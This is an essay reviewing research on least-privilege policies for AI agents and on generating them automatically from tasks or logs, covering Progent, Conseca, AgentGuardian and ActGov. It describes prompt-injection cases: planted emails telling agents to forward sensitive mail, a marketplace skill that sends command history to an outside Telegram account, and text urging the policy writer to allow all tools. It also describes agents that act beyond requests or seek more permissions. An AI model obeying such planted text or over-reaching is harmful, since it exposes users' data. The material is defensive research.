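# Can automatic policy generation make least privilege practical for AI agents?

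## Least privilege, agent policies and the record of policies that stay too broad

Least privilege is the principle that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This standard statement comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their main reason was to limit damage. A program that cannot delete files will not delete them by accident, and when someone has misused a permission, investigators need to examine only the programs that held it. They compared the principle to the military rule of "need to know".

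Fifty years later, the principle also applies to language models. Companies and individuals now let them send email, edit files and run commands, and someone has to decide what each system may do. Language models and usage logs may also make the necessary rules easier to write. Whether that would change much depends on why people so rarely wrote and kept narrow rules before.

### An email agent and its policy

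An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as email, files or a shell. Suppose a user asks an email agent to find the September invoice from a supplier, Acme, and forward it to Dana in accounts. The agent has tools to search the mailbox and to read, send and delete messages. A tool call is one request to run a named tool with given arguments, such as "send this attachment to Dana". Software outside the model can inspect each call and refuse it.

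Applying least privilege to an agent requires a policy, a set of machine-checked rules that define which actions the agent may take, on which resources and with which arguments. A narrow policy for the invoice task would let the agent search and read email, send only to Dana's address, and delete nothing. The arguments matter as much as the list of tools, because an agent allowed to send to any recipient can mail anything in the mailbox to anyone.

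An over-grant is a permission that the policy gives but the task does not need. Here, deletion and the open recipient field would both be over-grants. An under-grant occurs when the policy withholds a permission the task needs, which blocks legitimate work. For example, if the policy lets the agent read only messages from Acme's own domain, but the invoice came from a billing firm that Acme uses, the agent cannot finish the task.

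Over-grants matter more for agents than for ordinary programs because of prompt injection: hostile instructions that an attacker places in text the agent will read, in order to redirect what it does. One of the messages in the mailbox might tell the agent to forward all password-reset emails to an outside address. Under the narrow policy that tool call fails, whatever the model makes of the instruction. (The attacker could still get the wrong attachment sent to Dana. Least privilege shrinks the damage and does not abolish it.)

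A change to a policy is an expansion if it allows any action the old policy did not, and a narrowing if it allows no new actions. Adding the billing firm's domain is an expansion, and dropping the delete tool is a narrowing. Swapping Dana's address for a colleague's is also an expansion, even though it doesn't make the policy longer.

### Narrow policies in theory, broad ones in use

The historical failure is a specific one. Plenty of systems can express narrow policies and enforce them. They end up running with broad ones.

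SELinux is a Linux component that checks what programs do against central rules. Walsh (2004), in *What is SELinux targeted policy?*, recounted that the Linux distribution Fedora first tried a strict SELinux policy, but it clashed with machines that users had customised, and the developers fell back to one that confined a few background services and left most processes unconfined. Android also uses SELinux to guard its system software. *SEPAL* (2021) analysed the rules that phone makers had added to Android's policy and found broad ones, including one that let every process on the device read link files belonging to every other process.

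Policies stay too broad partly because people notice missing permissions sooner than excess ones, as Saltzer and Schroeder had already pointed out. A missing permission stops somebody's work, so it tends to get fixed, while an excess one can go unnoticed through years of normal use and, left alone, tends to stay.

The most detailed recent measurement comes from cloud computing, where a provider's identity and access management (IAM) system controls what each account or program may do. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Overprivilege Analysis of Security Policies in Serverless Cloud Applications*, examined 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs small functions on demand. Each function runs under a role, so a developer can give every function a different, very short list of permissions.

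The tool PrivLess infers from source code which permissions each function needs, without running it. It first builds a table that maps every call to an Amazon service to the permission the call requires. This information is scattered across Amazon's documentation, so PrivLess extracts candidate mappings in six ways, including from naming conventions, the official list of valid actions and annotations in Amazon's programming kits, and settles disagreements by weighted vote. It then reads the application's configuration file to find where each function begins, follows the code that the function calls, and collects every request to a cloud service. For example, a request to fetch an object from S3, Amazon's file storage, requires `s3:GetObject`, or `s3:GetObjectVersion` if the request includes a version number. PrivLess combines the permissions for all these requests into its inferred list of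 what the function needs.

PrivLess then corrects the inferred permissions. It drops any that the developer never granted, on the assumption that developers' policies already work. It also restores some granted permissions that code analysis can miss, such as permission to write logs. It restores a permission only if it belongs to a service that the function visibly uses, the analysis has not found another function in the application using it, and it does not give write access to a function that only reads. If *G* is the set of permissions granted to a function and *R* is the corrected set it requires, the excess is *G* \ *R*, the permissions in *G* that are not in *R*.

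This procedure cannot detect missing permissions because it assumes that there are none. It can also overstate how many permissions are unnecessary. If code reaches a service through a route the analysis misses, PrivLess counts a necessary permission as unnecessary unless the correction step fixes the error.

One application in the study, a task-management service, has five functions that work on one database table. A single policy gives all five the same six permissions, though each function needs only one: to query the table, scan it, or get, put, update or delete an item. The function that lists tasks needs only to scan the table, but an attacker who took it over could delete every record. The tool counts 30 grants, six for each function, and removing the 25 that aren't needed would cut the total by 83.3%.

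In their appendix, Yeboah-Duako and Datta break down what appears to be the same application by function. The query permission is the only one that no function uses, and removing it eliminates 5 of the 30 grants. Eliminating another 20 requires the developer to replace the one shared policy with five separate ones, which someone then has to maintain. Most developers in the sample had not done this. Of the 789 applications, 699 used a single policy for all their functions, and 52 used only function-level policies.

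Across the whole sample, 376 applications (47.7%) held permissions beyond their inferred need. Yeboah-Duako and Datta report two different pairs of means for permissions granted and needed, and do not reconcile them. The introduction gives 418.75 granted against 1.55 needed, while the results section gives 683.37 against 2.40, with medians of 9 and 1. The lower pair may be averages per function, since dividing the totals in the results section (538,390 granted, 1,896 required) by the 1,293 functions in the sample gives about 416 and 1.5. In both pairs, the mean grant is more than 250 times the mean need.

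Wildcards account for nearly all of that ratio. A wildcard is a pattern that stands for many permissions. For example, `s3:*` grants every action on S3, more than a hundred of them, and a bare `*` grants every action on every Amazon service. Ten applications used the bare form, and 163 used a wildcard for a whole service.

| Applications | Number | Mean permissions granted | Share with any excess |
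|---|---|---|---|
| Without wildcards in their permissions | 605 | 14.72 | 44.1% |
| With wildcards in their permissions | 184 | 2,877.62 | 59.2% |

Multiplying out the rows shows that the 184 wildcard users hold about 98% of all the permissions that developers granted in the sample. A figure like 418.75 therefore describes very few applications, and about half of the 789 showed no excess. Wildcards explain how large the excess gets but much less of how often it occurs, because some 267 of the 376 applications with an excess had no wildcard in their permissions. Their developers had listed permissions by name and still granted too many.

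A function with "no excess" can still have too much access, because the count covers actions but not the resources they apply to. A function that needs and holds only `s3:GetObject` passes, even if its policy lets it read every storage bucket in the account. Resource wildcards appeared in 630 applications (79.8%), and 354 of those used the unrestricted form. Some narrower wildcards are sensible, such as the one PrivLess writes when a function reads many files from the same folder, so the 79.8% figure does not measure over-grants.

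It is unclear how far these findings apply to companies. Yeboah-Duako and Datta drew on public GitHub repositories with at least ten stars, and the appendix describes one of their five case studies as a standard starter project for beginners to copy. The sample is better evidence of the policies developers write when left to themselves than of those in use at a bank, for example. A company may have a security team that reviews policies, but it may also have ten years of accumulated roles that nobody dares to change.

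### Agent skills

Agents have no comparable record yet, but public marketplaces already offer add-ons called agent skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a procedure. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 68,312 usable skills from these marketplaces and examined whether each one took actions beyond the user's request. One skill in the study is described as a tool for logging work sessions and charting them. Its instructions also direct the agent to send the report and the machine's network settings and command history to an outside Telegram account.

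For each suspicious action, Wu and colleagues' tool generates tasks that should trigger it, runs the skill, and runs it again with the action removed. The action counts as over-privileged if the request did not authorise it, or if the task succeeds just as well without it. A language model makes both judgements. Wu and colleagues confirmed over-privileged actions in 6,590 skills, or 9.6%. They checked a sample of the positives by hand and found that about 94% were correct. Most cases came from the plain-language instructions, and a minority came from the scripts.

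The 9.6% and 47.7% figures don't show that agents are closer to least privilege than cloud functions, because PrivLess counts what a function is permitted to do, while Wu and colleagues counted what a skill does in a particular task. Their total would not include a well-behaved skill running inside an agent with access to the whole disk. There is evidence that skills routinely overreach, but these figures don't show how broad the permissions of the agents running them are.

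### Four candidate obstacles

Several things could have kept policies broad, and they call for different remedies.

Writing a correct narrow policy the first time takes effort. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people who must translate their protection needs into a very different specification language will make errors, and these languages have not become easier to use. According to *Policy Description Language for Authorization using Logic-Based Programming* (2026), even the simplified SELinux policy that ships as the default for individual users has nearly 40,000 lines of rules, and a person who understands each line may still have no idea what the rules do together.

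Maintenance is the effort of keeping a policy correct as software, tools, staff and tasks change. For example, cloud providers split old permissions into finer ones, and Yeboah-Duako and Datta note that developers often neglect to update their policies to match. One photo application in their study gave all 18 of its functions seven permissions for Amazon's image-recognition service, although none of the functions calls it. The permissions may be left over from a feature that a developer planned but never built, or built and then removed.

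Ownership concerns who has the authority, knowledge and incentive to set a policy and answer for it. The developer knows what the code does, the security team answers for a breach, and someone else may control the account. Yeboah-Duako and Datta emailed the owners of their five case-study applications in June 2026 with their findings and recommended fixes, and had received no reply by the time of writing. This is weak evidence, since volunteers have no obligation to reply, but it shows that owners may not respond even when told what is wrong and how to fix it.

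The last candidate is breakage, meaning legitimate work that fails because a policy is too narrow, plus the effort of finding and fixing the failure. Wu and colleagues measured a version of this. When they removed the actions they had confirmed as over-privileged, only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks (57.83%) still finished, because an action that one task doesn't need may be essential to another. All 249 finished when they instead made each action conditional on the user's request.

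All four obstacles are real, but there is dispute over which of them, if removed alone, would have made policies narrower. A policy generator, which is software that writes a policy from a task description, a document, source code or logs, directly reduces the effort of writing policies. If that effort was what kept policies broad, generators should make narrow policies normal. If it was one of the other obstacles, a generator will produce narrow policies that go out of date, that nobody has the authority to approve, or that someone widens the first time an agent gets stuck.

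The PrivLess data can't show which of these explanations is right, because they measure how broad the policies were but not why. Yeboah-Duako and Datta conclude that manual management has failed and that automated analysis is therefore essential. Their data do show the failure, at least for open-source projects. But to conclude that automation is essential, we also need evidence of what people do once software has told them which permissions to remove. That evidence exists because Android developers and cloud customers have had recommenders for years. A recommender is software that advises a person to remove or narrow existing permissions and leaves the change to them.

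## The case that language models remove the cost of writing policies

Recommenders work on standing permissions, but the optimistic case for agents relies on software that works out a new set of permissions when each task begins and discards it when the task ends.

Companies can't practically set employees' permissions task by task. An accounts clerk does dozens of things in a day, most of which nobody writes down beforehand, and an administrator who reset her permissions for each one would have no time for anything else. Companies instead give her a role with every permission it might require. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that the work of setting permissions for each task forced this compromise, and that companies now repeat it with agents although the reason for it is gone. An agent's task arrives as text before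 the agent acts, so a program can read the text and compute the permissions.

Fixed permissions suit agents badly because one agent does many kinds of work. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) discusses an attack that would have failed if the agent's access token had only allowed it to read one code repository. But the same user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires the agent to write code, and the task after that may need a different repository. A token that covers all three tasks gives the agent more access than any one of them needs.

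Noyan tried to measure the benefit of setting permissions for each task, using 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments. An agent can hold up to 15 permissions, such as reading the database or emailing outsiders. Each permission has a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, and the weights add up to 31. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of that weight on average. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted the permissions it needed raised the figure to 84.4%. A system that withholds too much can score well on this measure, because removing permissions that a task needs also raises the score. The model withheld at least one needed permission in about a fifth of the test tasks.

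The prediction has to come from outside the agent. In Noyan's earlier design, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), the agent has no role in setting its own permissions, because an agent under an attacker's influence would invent reasons to get as many as possible.

Producing permissions this way takes little time. Noyan's model took about fourteen minutes to train on a single graphics processor. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, ask a general-purpose language model for a whole policy and put the delay at seconds per task. They consider it ideal for security experts to write a custom policy for every situation an agent meets, but because that is impractical, they use a language model as the next best option. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, also identify writing policies for many different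 situations as a challenge for least privilege. Their proposed system, AgentSandbox, keeps revising its own data-sharing rules based on how past tasks went, using a score that balances completing tasks against protecting privacy, so users don't have to write the rules.

These designs still require some human work. Noyan's model learned from 500 tasks labeled with the right permissions, and the labels came from a written company policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian's system needs documentation for each tool, a few example policies to imitate, and a developer to decide which information to trust. But people do this work once per agent or tool, not once per task. Tsai and Bagdasarian added an email tool and a set of file commands to their prototype in less than a day.

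All of this assumes that the text of a task is enough to determine which permissions it needs. That is nearly true of "forward the September invoice to Dana", but with "pay whoever we paid last month", the agent has to look up the payee before a person or a machine can write a narrow rule.

### How Progent writes and changes a policy

Progent handles such tasks by letting the policy change while the agent works. Shi, He and colleagues first described the system in 2025 and have revised it since.

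A Progent policy is a list of rules about tool calls. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum payment or a list of permitted recipients. Before any tool runs, ordinary code compares the call with the rules. In the language as first published, the code checks the rules for that tool in order of priority, with forbidding rules ahead of allowing ones at the same priority, and applies the first rule whose conditions hold. If there is no such rule, the code blocks the call. By default, the agent then gets a message with the reason, so it can try another way. Because no language model takes part in this check, hostile text can't manipulate one into allowing a call.

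The language model writes the rules. It receives descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and it returns a list of the tools the task needs, with limits on their arguments. At this point the agent hasn't opened an email or a web page, so an attacker who can only plant text in such places can't yet have influenced the policy. (Shi and colleagues assume that the request itself is honest.) People can add general rules that hold for every task, such as a ban on deleting databases, and the model's updates don't change them.

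After each tool call, Progent first prompts the model to decide whether the call could have produced information that justifies changing the policy. The model sees the request and the call but not the result, so that an attacker's text can't influence this decision. If the model answers yes, it is then shown the result and the current rules, and it writes a new version of the rules. Hostile text can reach the model at this second stage, because the result may be an attacker's email.

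One example in the paper shows why the updates are worth that risk. A user asks a banking agent to send money to Apple, based on past transactions. The first policy lets the agent pay anyone because it can't specify Apple's account number until the agent finds it. Once a trusted lookup tool returns the number, an update can restrict payments to that account. In another example, an update has to add a permission. An agent is collecting employees' hobbies from Slack, a workplace messaging service, and one person answers with a link to a blog, which the agent needs permission to open.

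Progent uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, rather than the language model, to tell these two changes apart. An SMT solver takes a set of logical conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that no such values exist. Here, it searches for a call that the new policy allows and the old one did not. If it proves that there is no such call, the change is a narrowing and takes effect at once. If it finds one, the change is an expansion and needs approval.

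Often neither the old policy nor the new one contains the other, as when an update swaps one recipient for another. Shi and colleagues count any such change as an expansion, no matter how much else the update removes. An earlier passage in the paper refers more loosely to policies that become strictly larger, which would leave such swaps unclassified. Counting swaps as expansions keeps the system safe, because if they went through automatically, an attacker could rewrite the policy at will, one replacement at a time.

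So as long as nobody approves an expansion, every later policy allows only calls that the first one allowed. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. The guarantee holds, but its value depends on the first policy, because the solver compares two policies with each other and cannot compare either with what the task needs. The banking agent can initially pay anyone. If the account number returned by the lookup belonged to an attacker, restricting payments to that account would still count as a narrowing, and Progent would apply it without human approval. The paper's example relies on a person knowing that the lookup tool is trustworthy.

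### An emailed to-do list

Shi and colleagues also explain the updates using an agent that has to carry out an emailed to-do list. An invented example of such a list illustrates each kind of update. A user asks her email agent to do the tasks on a list that her manager, Priya, sent this morning. The tasks are to schedule a meeting with Tom for Thursday, send the budget file to the finance team's mailbox, and reply to a customer's complaint.

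| Moment | Policy the model proposes | Any newly allowed call? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent reads anything | Search and read email | (first policy) | Takes effect |
| After it reads Priya's list | Also book a meeting with Tom, and send email to finance and the customer | Yes | Waits for approval |
| After it books the meeting | Drop the calendar tool | No | Takes effect |
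| After finance's automatic reply gives a new address | Replace the old finance address with the new one | Yes | Waits for approval |
| After it reads the complaint, which contains a planted instruction | Also send email to an outside address | Yes | Waits for approval |

The first policy is this narrow because the model hasn't seen the list. Priya's email, like any email, is untrusted text, and its contents become permissions only when somebody approves the second policy.

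The change of address is awkward to handle because the old and new policies overlap without either containing the other, and because the event looks exactly like a common fraud in which criminals write to announce new payment details. The solver can't tell a real change of address from a false one, so it can only make sure that the question goes to an approver.

Automatic narrowing also has a drawback. If Tom turns down Thursday and the agent has to book another day, it needs the calendar tool back, and restoring that permission counts as an expansion even though the policy allowed it ten minutes earlier.

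Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, suggest a way for agents to ask for approval less often. The user could agree in advance that instructions on a manager's task list may lead only to certain kinds of action. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a fact in an email that settles a choice the user has already permitted, such as which Tom is meant, from a proposal for something the user never permitted. Only the proposal needs approval. A person still has to set a good boundary before the agent sees any list.

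### What the tests found

Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on two benchmarks, using an August 2024 version of GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. One of them, AgentDojo, simulates assistants for banking, Slack, travel booking and office work, and plants hostile instructions in the data that tools return. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as they did without it. The only human-written rules in this test allowed the tools that only read data.

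Agent Security Bench (ASB) is a harder test because the attacker can also add one malicious tool to the agent's tools. Shi and colleagues used no hand-written rules on ASB, and attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

Much of the gain on AgentDojo seems to come from controlling tool arguments. One rival defence used a language model to choose which tools a task needed and removed the others. It stopped fewer attacks than Progent and interfered with legitimate work more often, since it could only keep or drop a tool such as "send money" as a whole.

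Shi and colleagues left two attacks out of the AgentDojo figure because Progent is not designed to stop them. Both attacks try to steer a travel agent towards a different but genuine hotel, and an agent with permission to book a hotel can book the wrong one. The exclusion is fair for a test of permissions, though users of a travel agent would care about such attacks.

In both main tests, Shi and colleagues accepted every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The solver still sorted the changes, but this didn't affect what the agent could do. The low figures are therefore impressive evidence for the rules GPT-4o wrote, but not for the solver's check. Evidence about the check comes from a further test, which compared four ways of handling changes.

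| Setting | What happens after the first policy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Updates disabled | The first policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Auto-deny | Narrowings take effect, expansions do not | Slightly under 1.0% |
| Auto-approve | All changes take effect | 1.0% |
| Manual approval | A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The first policy provided most of the protection. Written from the user's request alone, it reduced attack success to 2.5% before any updates. This is the best evidence for the argument from machine-readable tasks. Updates helped even when nobody checked them, apparently because nearly all of them narrowed the policy. Rejecting the updates that expanded it helped only a little more, so on this benchmark the solver's check adds a guarantee but little measurable safety.

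The 0% under manual approval is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never leave the payment tool open to any recipient and would reject an update that added a malicious address. Under that assumption, attacks that depend on adding a malicious address will fail.

After the solver's check, 6% of policy updates were expansions and needed approval. How often this interrupts a user depends on the number of updates per task. If a task had five updates, each with an independent 6% chance of being an expansion, about one task in four would pause for approval. A task with fifty updates would pause about three times.

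Shi and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the policy updates. Some planted text telling the model to allow all tools or to add whatever the attack required, and others used an automated system to search for wordings that worked. Although every expansion still took effect, these attacks raised the attack success rate only marginally. The choice of policy-writing model affected the rate somewhat more, but it stayed below 5% with every model they tried.

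Newer agents also need less protection from policies. Without any defence, only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, and Progent reduced this to 0.5%. That is still a large relative improvement, but a policy had far fewer attacks to stop than with GPT-4o.

On ASB, attack success fell to 0% when Shi and colleagues wrote the rules by hand using additional knowledge of their own, and they could prove that these rules blocked every attack in the set. Most of the attacks that had got past the generated policies used tools with names and descriptions very close to those of genuine ones. Shi and colleagues think that a person would also struggle to pick them out without knowing beforehand which tools to trust. The generator could write the rule, but neither the task nor the tool descriptions identified the trusted tools. In a real organisation,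 somebody would have to know which tools these were and supply that information.

These benchmarks consist of separate tasks in simulated accounts. Every task starts with a new policy and the same set-up. Nobody uses the agent for months, justifies a policy to an auditor, or takes one over from a colleague who has left. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to three existing agent frameworks and products, including LangChain and OpenHands, and attacks again succeeded about 1% of the time. But they reused AgentDojo's tasks, moved to new servers, so the result shows that Progent works with other people's software without testing it on the tasks people use that software for.

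Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool can start sending data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. Rules about names and arguments would still allow the call.

Attack success is also an indirect measure of how narrow a policy is, because an unnecessary permission affects the score only if an attack in the benchmark tries to use it. For example, needlessly letting an agent empty the mailbox doesn't worsen a policy's score if none of the attacks involves emptying it. Zhou and Zhang want benchmarks to count the permissions left unused in a run, and to change grants and services while the agent is working.

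### Conseca, which writes one policy and keeps it

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, is simpler than Progent. When a user makes a request, a language model writes a policy for it, and ordinary code checks each call against that policy, as in Progent. The policy stays the same until the task ends, so Conseca doesn't need a solver to sort updates.

The model that writes the policy receives the user's request along with information the developer has marked as trusted, meaning that attackers are unlikely to control it. In the prototype, this information includes the date, the user's name, the email addresses and categories on the system, and the names of files and folders. The model does not receive the contents of emails and files, although the agent can read them. Trusted information allows the model to write narrower rules. For example, a model given the team's addresses can limit an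 agent to those, where otherwise it might have to allow everyone at the company.

Conseca also writes a plain-language reason next to each rule so that a user or an auditor can review the policy. In the paper's example, a user called Alice asks the agent to read her unread work email and respond to anything urgent. The policy forbids deleting email and allows sending it if the sender is Alice, the recipient matches a pattern for work addresses, and the subject contains the word "urgent".

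This short policy shows how hard it is to get such rules right. According to the written reason, the recipient must be one of the users on the work email list. But the pattern as printed accepts any text that contains "@work.com", which allows everyone at the company and even outside addresses such as bob@work.com.example.net. The rule about the subject line, on the other hand, would block a reply headed "Re: server down". The policy therefore allows too much in one place and too little in another, even though the written reason sounds plausible. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that such patterns are a weak point of the prototype, and they rely on experts, possibly automated, to check that the rules match the reasons. Progent's solver wouldn't help here, because it detects changes between policies and this policy never changes.

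Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on 20 file and email tasks, five times each, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none under one that forbade every change to files or mail, because every task required writing something. To test security, they planted an email asking for all messages about urgent vulnerabilities to be forwarded to a certain employee. The unrestricted agent forwarded the messages even when its task was only to sort the mail, but the agent with Conseca did not. Conseca's task-specific policies therefore let the agent complete about as many tasks as the loose fixed policy did, and they also stopped an attack that the loose policy allowed. The evidence is limited to a single attack and 20 invented tasks, and Tsai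 and Bagdasarian call the results preliminary.

Conseca allowed the forwarding in one case, when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails and the planted email looked like one of those tasks. Conseca's policy writer can't read the emails, so it can't determine which actions the tasks require and has to allow too much or too little. Tsai and Bagdasarian describe this as a fundamental limit, giving the example of a request to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. Progent lets the policy writer read the email, but holds back any expansion of the policy until somebody approves it. The policy can then adapt to what the agent finds, but the policy writer is less protected from hostile text than Conseca's, and the approver has to be able to tell a real task from a planted one.

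### Other designs, and the choice of plan

Zhou and Zhang's survey covers many more systems, which differ most in where their rules come from. AgentSpec gives people a language for writing rules that specific events trigger. GuardAgent writes code to perform the checks, and ShieldAgent extracts its rules from policy documents. DRIFT, which is closer to Progent, predicts the sequence of tool calls that a task should involve, with limits on their arguments, and can revise both during the task. Task Shield checks whether each step contributes to the user's goal, which Zhou and Zhang treat as a test of relevance, not a grant of permission. Janus applies the user's standing rules first and passes any call they don't approve to an assistant, which can consult the user. Shi and colleagues point out that neither Conseca nor DRIFT has a deterministic check on the rules that its language model writes.

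Another system in the survey, MiniScope, waits until the agent has proposed a plan and then selects permissions that cover it. This avoids some guesswork, but every design that starts from the task faces the difficulty that there may be several ways to do the same job. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent has to write a report from approved records. It could process them on the user's machine, or fetch a larger set of data and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, so a generator that grants exactly those permissions is working correctly, even though the first plan would produce the same report while disclosing much less data.

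Zhou and Zhang would therefore have the agent look for a plan that fits the permissions it already holds, and ask for more only if no such plan is adequate. Agents don't reliably do this on their own. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa say that agents often pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would be enough, and propose showing the agent which permissions each option requires while it is still planning.

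A generator that writes the policy before the agent acts has to predict the agent's plan, and a wrong prediction blocks legitimate work. In the Conseca tests, the agent sometimes tried to create an empty summary file before writing to it, which the task didn't strictly require. The policy blocked this step, and the agent failed to find another way. Nothing in the request indicated this habit, but a log of the agent's earlier runs would have shown it.

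## The case for generating policies from logs of what an agent did

A log records steps that nobody would think to put in a task description, such as creating an empty file first. A policy generated from the log will permit those steps, so nobody has to describe the work in advance.

Generating policies from logs predates language-model agents. As *VEPA* (2026) notes, researchers were mining access rules from logs by 2014, and Amazon's CloudTrail-based policy generator and Netflix's Repokid later applied the approach to cloud accounts. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, a paper by Amazon researchers, assumes that a policy should allow an application to do no more than it was seen doing over some period, such as 90 days.

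Logs also let people test a policy before relying on it. Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, treat a policy as a prediction of which actions people will need. Using 4.7 million events from one organisation's Amazon account, they build rules from one part of the log (the observation period) and count errors in the part that follows (the operation period). These errors are either under-grants, which are actions people attempted but the policy would have refused, or over-grants, which are actions the policy would have allowed but nobody performed.

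Their program adds one rule at a time, each time choosing the candidate with the highest score:

score = *C* + *ω*(1 − *O*)

*C* is the share of the still-unexplained log entries that the rule would cover. *O* is the share of all possible actions that the rule would allow without support from those entries. The weight *ω* sets how heavily these over-grants count against a rule. It can't be derived from the log, so an organisation has to set it by deciding how much blocked work it will accept in return for less exposure.

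### How AgentGuardian turns runs into rules

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to agents. People first use the agent for a staging period while software records its prompts, reasoning and tool calls. The method assumes that nobody attacks or misleads the agent during this period.

The policy generator builds a graph of tool sequences from these records. Each point on the graph is a tool at a particular stage of a run, and an arrow joins two points if one call directly followed the other in at least one recorded run. The agent may later follow only the paths on the graph. In one example, a research agent lists the files in a folder, reads one or more of them, and then searches the internet. It can't start with the search. Controlling the sequence can stop attacks that a list of permitted tools would miss because each step is legitimate by itself, such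 as copying private data to a temporary file and then emailing that file.

The generator then derives limits on each tool's inputs. It converts every recorded call into a list of 150 numbers that represent the input, the model's reasoning, the result, and measurements such as the time of day. It then groups calls with similar numbers. For each group, it finds the range of the measurements and builds a text pattern from what the inputs share, such as a folder name or an email domain. A language model merges overlapping patterns.

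At run time, the software allows a call only if the graph permits it at that stage and its input fits the limits of at least one group. Otherwise, the software raises an alert and notifies the agent's model, and in serious cases it shuts the agent down.

Abaev and colleagues print one of the resulting policies, for reading files. It allows the agent to read nearly every text file it can reach, because a third alternative in the policy's pattern accepts any path without spaces. In the caption, they describe the policy as restricting the agent to text files in two folders, with a further limit on file names in one of them. The policy also limits reading to between 07:33 and 20:25, the earliest and latest times in the log, so it would refuse requests from someone working late.

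Abaev and colleagues ran their tests on two applications: one that researches a topic and emails a summary, and one that diagnoses computer faults. For each application, they wrote 100 ordinary requests, using 60 to generate the policy and keeping 40 for testing. They also added ten misleading requests for each.

| Application | Misleading requests accepted | Ordinary requests wrongly blocked | Ordinary requests that failed through the model's own errors |
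|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Assistant | 0 of 10 | 5 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| IT Support | 2 of 10 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Both | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |

The last column counts the six runs in which the model, GPT-4.1, invented file names or proposed irrelevant tools. The policy flagged all of them, which is a benefit. But both kinds of failure interrupt the user, and together they affected 14 of 80 ordinary requests, or about one in six.

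Twenty misleading requests are too few to establish a miss rate, since two misses are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Some of the printed examples, such as an email address with two @ signs, are also easy to catch, while a competent attacker would supply a valid address. The ordinary test requests came from the same set as the staging requests, so they probably resembled the log more closely than real users' later requests would.

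### ActGov adds attacks, a solver and an administrator

A log of legitimate work can't show which unrecorded actions are dangerous and which are merely unusual. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a language model draft rules from three kinds of material. Tool specifications show which actions send data out or delete something, recorded runs of legitimate tasks show which rules are too strict, and recorded runs of successful attacks show which rules are missing. The model's instructions let it use attack records only to restrict the agent, not to justify new permissions.

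The rules refer to a fixed set of facts about each call, such as whether it sends data outside and whether a recipient's address came from the user or from untrusted text. Ordinary code determines most of these facts, but a language model picks the answer from a short list when it depends on understanding text. Some rules limit each task to the tools it needs, some forbid certain actions in every task, and others require approval or a further check when, for example, the agent has made up an address.

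ActGov then uses an SMT solver to search for any combination of facts under which the draft would violate a security requirement set in advance. If the solver finds one, the model revises the rules. Once the solver has proved that none exists, an administrator reviews the policy, which then stays fixed. Progent's solver, by contrast, compares a new policy with an old one.

The proof is reliable only if the facts it uses are correct. If the model labels an attacker's address as the user's own choice, the policy can meet every requirement and still allow the message to be sent there. The solver also doesn't check whether the agent can finish its work, so that needs to be tested by experiment.

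Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of longer, more open-ended tasks in which the agent often must act on information from outside sources. The table shows the share of legitimate tasks that an agent running on the model DeepSeek-v4-pro completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Benchmark | No defence | Policy learned from the same benchmark | Policy learned from the other benchmark |
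|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 87.8% | 75.5% | 22.4% |
| AgentDyn | 76.7% | 60.0% | 10.0% |

Policies tested on the benchmark they were learned from reduced attack success from 6.1% to zero on AgentDojo and from 8.6% to 0.7% on AgentDyn. Policies learned from the other benchmark stopped every attack but also blocked most of the agent's work.

The AgentDyn results give some support to the case for logs. When Zhang and colleagues ran Progent with the same model, the agent completed 81.6% of AgentDojo tasks, more than with ActGov, but only 21.7% of AgentDyn tasks. Recorded runs seem to help most when the request reveals little about the steps to come. However, they split the benchmark by pairs of task and attack, not by task. The AgentDyn completion rates all correspond to whole numbers out of 60, the benchmark's full set of legitimate tasks, so the test probably included tasks that the policy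 generator had already seen. ActGov's 60.0% may therefore overstate how well its policy handles new tasks.

A human reviewer also helped produce the policy behind that figure, which GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, wrote over ten rounds of revision. When Zhang and colleagues removed the reviewer, cut the process to five rounds, used half the training material and tried three other models as policy writers, completion on AgentDyn fell to between 28.3% and 53.3%. Attack success stayed at or below 0.7%. Because so much changed at once, the drop can't be attributed to the missing reviewer, but the policies clearly became too strict rather than too loose.

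### What 200 runs leave out

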